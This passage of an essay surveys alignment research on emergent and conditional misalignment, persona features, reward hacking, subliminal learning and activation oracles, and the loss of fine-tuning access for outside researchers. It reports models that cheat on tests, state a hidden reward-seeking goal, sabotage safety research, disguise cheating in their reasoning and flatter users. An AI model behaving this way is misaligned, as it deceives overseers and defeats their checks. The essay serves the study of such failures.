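The controls show which data cause the effect, but not what changes inside the model. Only OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals. Wang and colleagues there trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can recognise.

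Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was active on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and took the 1,000 that had risen most. To find out which of them affected behaviour, they steered the model by changing its activations at every token:

h′ = h + αd,

where h is the activation, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They adjusted α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it almost completely cured the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained to give bad legal information, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

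The rise in this one feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to pick the feature. The steering experiments are better evidence, because in them the researchers changed the feature and observed the result.

A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features whose activation fell most during fine-tuning. Restoring some of them realigned the misaligned models. Fine-tuning on bad data therefore seems to weaken the model's usual assistant persona as well as strengthen a malicious one.

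Part of the OpenAI study did not require access to model internals. Wang and colleagues wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. The wrong answers in every field produced emergent misalignment. An outsider with a fine-tuning endpoint and permission to train on such data could have run much the same experiment.

### Small open models

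Outsiders can study the mechanism in an open-weight model if the model shows emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that would produce the effect. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group tested models with as few as half a billion weights, and that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

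Turner's group produced the misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA add-on to a single weight matrix. LoRA adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. At rank 1, the add-on to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix has 10,000 trainable numbers, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. A 14-billion-weight model takes up 28 gigabytes, so this work fits on one rented H100.

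Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied a similar model with a simpler method than OpenAI's. They subtracted the model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several differently trained models more aligned. The method required the weights but no sparse autoencoder.

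Work outside OpenAI also supports its account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning on bad data amplified features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for texts linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This search can't be done through an API, because it requires the pretraining data as well as the weights.

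### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data in different proportions. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They suggested using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

A later API experiment makes the advantage of model internals less clear. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the eight questions in two ways. When asked plainly, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, it did so 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment appeared with as little as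 5%. The misalignment could be detected through the API, but only with a prompt that resembled the training data, whereas the rise in OpenAI's feature showed up on ordinary questions.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

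The finding also qualifies a reassuring result from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues had reduced the misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues instead used up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and the model passed the ordinary test. With the Python-string prompt, however, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that prompt. Such answers are rare, but a widely used chatbot could still give many of them.

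### Anthropic's reward-hacking study

Training a model on deliberately bad code is artificial. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect could arise by accident in a company's own training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. In one version, they had first trained the model on synthetic documents describing the tricks, and in another, they described the tricks in the prompt.

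As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming. According to Evans's account on 80,000 Hours, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was reward and that it should tell the user something more pleasant. When Anthropic had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

This study needed Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments, which outsiders don't have. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute said this lack of access was a blocker for their follow-up work. They rebuilt the experiment with open-weight models and open tools and published it as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

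Their models often learned to cheat, but the misalignment was uneven. In the version with synthetic documents, two runs of Olmo, a fully open model with 7 billion weights, had average misalignment rates of 12.8% and 10.0% across the tests. Most of this came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which the two runs scored 65% and 39%. On Betley's questions they scored only 2.5% and 3.5%. Two runs of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, averaged about 6%. OpenAI's open-weight models never learned to cheat in this version.

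Golechha and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the size of the models, the training environments or something in Claude's earlier training. They also found that when they penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point, it still cheated but wrote its reasoning as if it were solving the problem, a behaviour MacDiarmid and colleagues had not described.

### Subliminal learning

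A purely behavioural experiment can sometimes reveal something about a model's internals. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Evans and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue thousands of sequences of random-looking numbers. They filtered the output and fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student then preferred owls about 60% of the time.

The preference for owls passed on reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Numbers from a GPT model did not pass it to a Llama model. If the numbers carried a hidden meaning associated with owls, any capable model should be able to pick it up. The likely explanation is that models with the same starting weights share arbitrary links between unrelated things, so training the student on the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's preferences. Cloud and colleagues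 could infer this without access to the weights, by changing the student model.

But they could not see how the links work. For *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues switched to open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its endpoint trains models. Subliminal learning was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model chose wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it chose them 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time with no system prompt. The researchers recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles by applying the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

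Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA, which seems right for the small models they tested. But their result may not explain the original finding, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its endpoint uses LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, where there would be little reason to use LoRA.

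### Activation oracles

Evans's group has also begun to study internals directly. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), they trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, or its own. The researchers run the model under study on a prompt, copy its activations and add them to the oracle's activations at placeholder tokens, rescaled to match:

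h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the copied activation and h is what the oracle had at that position. A question in ordinary English follows, such as whether the text is positive. The oracle learns from about a million examples, for which the answers are known.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that concealed information. One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internals. On two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, in which the researchers began the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

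They also tried the oracle on models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, which means it identified the subject of the training but did not detect anything wrong with the model. Most of these models were hardly misaligned outside the subject of their training, so a higher score may not have been possible. Black-box methods did slightly worse.

Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took 10 hours on an H100, which an outsider can afford to rent. Co-authors at Anthropic trained the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, whose weights are private.

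Evans himself called the oracles' performance "mixed". An oracle always produces a fluent answer, and some of its answers are made up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also be merely reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. The paper offers partial fixes through better training data and activations from several layers.

### Is black-box access enough?

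Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than a model's inputs and outputs. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to test them all, so queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the fault.

They use flattery as an example of what access to internals could add. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. By sampling answers, the auditor can only collect examples for and against this. Showing that the model's activations don't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it can't flatter them in this way. They also want auditors to see training data, code and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box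 access. Golechha and colleagues had trouble reproducing Anthropic's result, which supports the case for this kind of access.

They count fine-tuning as a deeper form of access because it changes the weights, so by their definitions Betley's experiment was not black-box work. They give OpenAI's fine-tuning service as an example of how a company can offer some of this deeper access without handing over the weights. The success of emergent misalignment research therefore does not show that plain queries are enough.

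*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit should include black-box tests at a minimum, because they work on any kind of model and measure how the system will behave in use. Internal evidence still has to be connected to behaviour before anyone can act on it.

Another reply is that behavioural work finds the phenomena that internal work then explains, as happened with emergent misalignment. OpenAI began its search for persona features from Betley's result and used Betley's questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. When they searched using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that rose most. But they don't know whether they could have picked out the features that matter without a behavioural test.

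I find the reply convincing for research but much less convincing for audits. A researcher needs to find one surprising behaviour, and cheap experiments on many datasets are a good way to find it. An auditor has to judge whether a model is safe in situations nobody has tried, and the fish recipes show how easily a harmless-looking model can pass. Evans accepts that internals would be ideal here, but he thinks current methods don't work well enough to replace behavioural tests, and he recommends testing in a much wider range of situations. He is somewhat hopeful that an activation oracle could detect a bad persona once a trigger has set it off. He is less optimistic about finding the trigger beforehand, because the activations may contain little sign of it while the model is behaving normally.

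## OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning and what remains

The research on the reversal curse, *Connecting the Dots* and the research on emergent misalignment all used OpenAI's fine-tuning endpoint, which OpenAI is now closing. On 7 May 2026, the company stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it also stopped accepting them from organisations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will not be able to start new jobs, according to OpenAI's published timeline for developers.

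Existing fine-tuned models keep working only as long as their base model does. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model fine-tuned from any of them on 5 January will last nine days.

In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT but said that nothing would change in the API "at this time". It later gave three months' notice of the API shutdown on 14 October. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and OpenAI cites no such concern for these models.

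The models used in the older studies have earlier retirement dates. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) dates GPT-3's retirement to January 2024, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Study | OpenAI models it trained | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
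| *The Reversal Curse* | GPT-3 | 4 January 2024 |
| *Connecting the Dots* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 23 October 2026 |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| *Conditional misalignment* | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that need fine-tuning. That reasoning makes sense for a business that wants a model to write in its house style, but it doesn't help a researcher like Betley, who trained a model on insecure code to find out what the training would do to it. Asking for insecure code in a prompt would not have shown the effects of training.

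OpenAI has announced no exemption for researchers. It says some developers may be able to keep using a retired model on dedicated capacity arranged through its sales team. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money already spent on training was wasted. Another complained that the remaining products left no room for machine learning experiments.

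Safety researchers are also losing access to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's models. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, urged them to try it despite some limitations and an identity check that required a photo of the user's face. According to the forum thread, the only model available for it was o4-mini, which was due to shut down in October.

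### Results that nobody can rerun

The published answers and training data will survive the shutdown, but nobody outside OpenAI will be able to ask the trained models a new question or train the same base model on a new control dataset. Both have mattered in past research. Dubiński and colleagues found leftover misalignment in models trained on the educational data by training new copies and asking the old questions in a new format. A researcher with a similar idea in February 2027 won't be able to try it on GPT-4o.

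*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows what such a follow-up can look like. It tests whether stopping the training early can prevent emergent misalignment. For open-weight models, the researchers went back through the saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. They took the latest one at which models trained on insecure and secure code did not differ significantly. They then measured how much of the task it had learned:

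progress = 100 × (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score),

where the score measures how secure the model's code is. If the score starts at 90 and ends at 10, a checkpoint that scores 30 has learned 75% of the task. The method has a weakness, since a difference can fail to reach significance just because the researchers sampled too few answers.

They could not apply it to GPT-4o. They report that OpenAI's service returned only the final model and did not let them set the batch size. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* contradicts this. It lists batch size among the job settings and describes a checkpoint after each of the last three passes through the data. Training for a single pass would produce only one checkpoint, which would explain part of the discrepancy. Either way, nobody will be able to look for an earlier safe checkpoint of GPT-4o after January.

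OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. That may be fine for a customer service bot, but in an experiment, changing the model changes what is being studied. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very different results with the educational data. If a result doesn't appear in a newer model, the original may have been a fluke, or the newer model may be different. Rerunning the original experiment would help determine which.

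*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recounts an earlier case. Johnson and Obradovich reported in 2024 that OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3 family, so they could no longer submit the prompts from their own published study. Readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could generate the data again.

Wolfrath and colleagues measured how common the problem is in biomedicine, using 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. They counted GPT-4o as having no retirement date, because OpenAI had not yet announced one. Including all 1,318 of its mentions would bring the share to 56%, but the true figure will be somewhat lower because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two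 years. There is no obvious reason for alignment research to do better. Anthropic retires models too, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 among those about to be retired.

A model can also change without being retired. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of machine translation, reports that a hosted version of Google's Gemma 4 changed partway through the study. With the same code, settings and prompts, 185 of 300 outputs came back empty, because the model had started to reason at length before answering and used up its 2,048-token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 fixed most cases, but 34 documents still did not finish.

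Empty outputs are easy to notice, but a small shift in how often a model flatters its users would be much harder to spot. A researcher who ran the control condition a month after the main one could mistake that shift for an experimental effect.

Fine-tuning jobs had the same problem. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer describes retraining GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously passed OpenAI's safety check. With the same seed and settings, the new model failed it. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. The customer's data was harmless, and researchers who deliberately train models on bad behaviour depend even more on what the company allows.

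### What OpenAI's newest models withhold

Prompting is still open to everyone, but it offers less than it did when Perez wrote his advice. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, users of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can't get log probabilities, set the temperature or switch off reasoning.

The loss of log probabilities matters most for rare answers. In the reversal test, Berglund and colleagues compared names with probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. Without log probabilities, a researcher would have to sample answers and count the names, and separating the two by two standard errors takes

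n ≈ 4(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 7 million answers.

Common answers are easy to detect by sampling. A hundred sampled answers would be enough to show that the models in the hidden-city task favoured the right food.

Losing control over temperature matters less. Best-of-N sampling still works as long as the answers vary, though a researcher can no longer raise the temperature for more variety or set it to match an earlier study.

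Compulsory reasoning is a bigger problem for Evans's work on out-of-context reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra names a hidden city correctly, it may have worked out the answer in text that the researcher never sees. OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, so a researcher could keep only the answers that used none, but there may not be any such answers.

The reasoning is hidden too. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers could see only a summary as of June 2026, and some had to verify their organisation first. In Anthropic's reward-hacking study, the model's written reasoning revealed that it was concealing its goal from the user. A summary might leave out such evidence, and the researcher couldn't check. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, writes out its reasoning in full before the final answer, as the programmer Armin Ronacher shows.

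The API can also bias an experiment without giving an error message. Many behavioural tests rewrite an earlier part of a conversation, for example to make the model seem to have lied already, and then measure what it does next. From GPT-6.2 onwards, the API discards the model's earlier reasoning after such an edit, and answers may get worse, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*. The edited conversation then differs from the original in both the edited text and the missing reasoning, so a harmless edit at the same point, such as a change of wording, would make a better control than no edit.

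OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment while it works as an agent, and can stop a conversation for review. If the model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs and the monitor stops 25 of those, a researcher who drops the unfinished runs will measure a misbehavior rate of 2.6% instead of 5%. Counting the stopped runs separately avoids this error.

Some models are harder to access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, only to approved organisations for their own life sciences research. Outsiders can't use models that a company hasn't released, so they depend on what the company chooses to publish about them.

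### Other places to train a model

Prompting OpenAI's models remains cheap. The experiment with 1,000 prompts and ten answers each costs $34 on GPT-6.1 Sol, the same as on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $1.70 on GPT-6 Luna. The real OpenAI bills will be higher, because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning at the same rate as for visible output. Since October, OpenAI has also offered eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in API credits, enough for 14 runs on Sol at $34 each.

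Cloud providers still offered fine-tuning for some closed models in 2026. Sawers reported in May that enterprise customers could fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. He doesn't say which versions, which matters to anyone who wants to study a current model. Microsoft also sold fine-tuning through Azure, and says it uses LoRA. Nief and colleagues' account of subliminal learning would require OpenAI's endpoint to use LoRA too. Microsoft's use of it makes that somewhat more likely, but Microsoft runs a separate service.

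A study that moves to one of these providers can lose its model in the same way. Open-weight models avoid that, and a researcher doesn't need to own GPUs to train them. In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a hosted training service. The customer writes the training loop, including the loss, on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines runs the computation on its GPUs. At launch, Tinker trained Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and let customers download the trained weights. A researcher can therefore keep every checkpoint and mask the user's tokens, rather than guess how the provider handled them.

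Researchers who want to study a model's internals can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project with public funding that runs large open-weight models on shared hardware. They send it code that reads or changes the model's activations. This suits steering experiments like those on the toxic persona, if the project hosts the model.

Hosts withdraw open-weight models too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* compared eight model variants, and a month after the measurements, four of them, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had disappeared from the service that ran them. The researchers correctly conclude that nobody can run the study as specified any more. But Google publishes Gemma's weights, so anyone can still download the model and come fairly close, which was never possible with text-davinci-003 because OpenAI didn't release its weights.

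In exchange for this security, researchers accept that the best open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones by some months. For many questions, this gap matters less than it sounds. Betley's group found much weaker emergent misalignment in the small open models it tried than in GPT-4o. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a model only months behind today's best is well ahead of it. Some open-weight models are therefore now strong enough for experiments that once needed OpenAI's endpoint. The largest need many GPUs, which is a reason to use a hosted service.

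Researchers can't learn from an open-weight model exactly how a particular commercial model would respond to the same training, because each company trains its models differently. Golechha and colleagues found that Anthropic's reward-hacking result only partly carries over to open models. How commercial models respond to training matters to the people who use GPT-6 or Claude every day, and after January, outsiders will have fewer ways to investigate it.

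### The cost of fifteen training runs

A small emergent misalignment study might use three datasets (insecure, secure and educational code), each with 6,000 examples of 300 tokens, or 1.8 million tokens per dataset. Training five models on each dataset for one pass takes 15 runs and 27 million tokens. With five runs per dataset, the researcher has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of missing an effect that appears in 30% of runs.

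A hosted service that charges by the token would bill the 15 runs for 27 million tokens. *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* (Willison, 2023) describes a customer who paid OpenAI $83.20 to train GPT-3.5 on 10.4 million tokens, or $8 per million. At that rate, the 15 runs would cost $216.

Renting a GPU may be cheaper. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and somewhat fewer with LoRA. For a model with 14 billion weights, the size of one that Turner's group trained, that makes

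6 × 14 billion × 27 million ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it reaches 30% of that in practice, the job takes about two hours. Even at a high price of $10 an hour, the computing would cost $21, though loading the model and fixing the code will add hours.

| Design | Training tokens | Cost at $8 per million | H100 hours, 14 billion weights |
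|---|---|---|---|
| 15 runs, one pass | 27 million | $216 | 2 |
| 15 runs, ten passes | 270 million | $2,160 | 21 |
| 100 runs, one pass | 180 million | $1,440 | 14 |

The last row is closer to a real project, since *Connecting the Dots* took just over 100 runs.

Testing adds little to the cost. Asking each of the 15 models Betley's eight questions a hundred times each produces 12,000 answers. Grading them with GPT-6 Luna costs $1.80 if it reads 500 tokens and writes 200 for each answer. The H100 also has to generate the answers, which total 3.6 million tokens, but this is a modest job if it generates many at once.

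So the main obstacle to moving this kind of study to open-weight models is the setup work rather than the cost, and a hosted service or a coding agent can now do much of that work.

### Precautions

Researchers who still have access to OpenAI's endpoint should run any missing controls before 6 January and spend the following week querying the trained models. The most valuable queries are those the original study left out, especially prompts that resemble the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found most of the hidden misalignment with such prompts. Saved answers can't replace a model, but they let others regrade the results or look for patterns nobody has thought of yet. Log probabilities are also worth saving where the API returns them.

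OpenAI's API can report a model's shutdown date, so a researcher can check it before choosing the model. Wolfrath and colleagues want papers to give the exact version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because "GPT-4o" alone covers several snapshots. An alias is worse because the model behind it can change during a study. OpenAI introduced the alias chat-latest in May 2026 and had pointed it at a new snapshot three times by early October, so a summer-long study that used it would have mixed several models. The translation study also recorded the date of access and the token limit, and all its outputs were released.

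The strongest safeguard is to repeat the main result on an open-weight model and archive the weights with the paper. With LoRA, researchers need to archive only the small set of added weights and the exact name of the base model, plus a copy of the base model if its licence allows. GPT-3 is no longer available, but anyone with the Llama weights can still repeat the Llama experiments in Berglund and colleagues' study.
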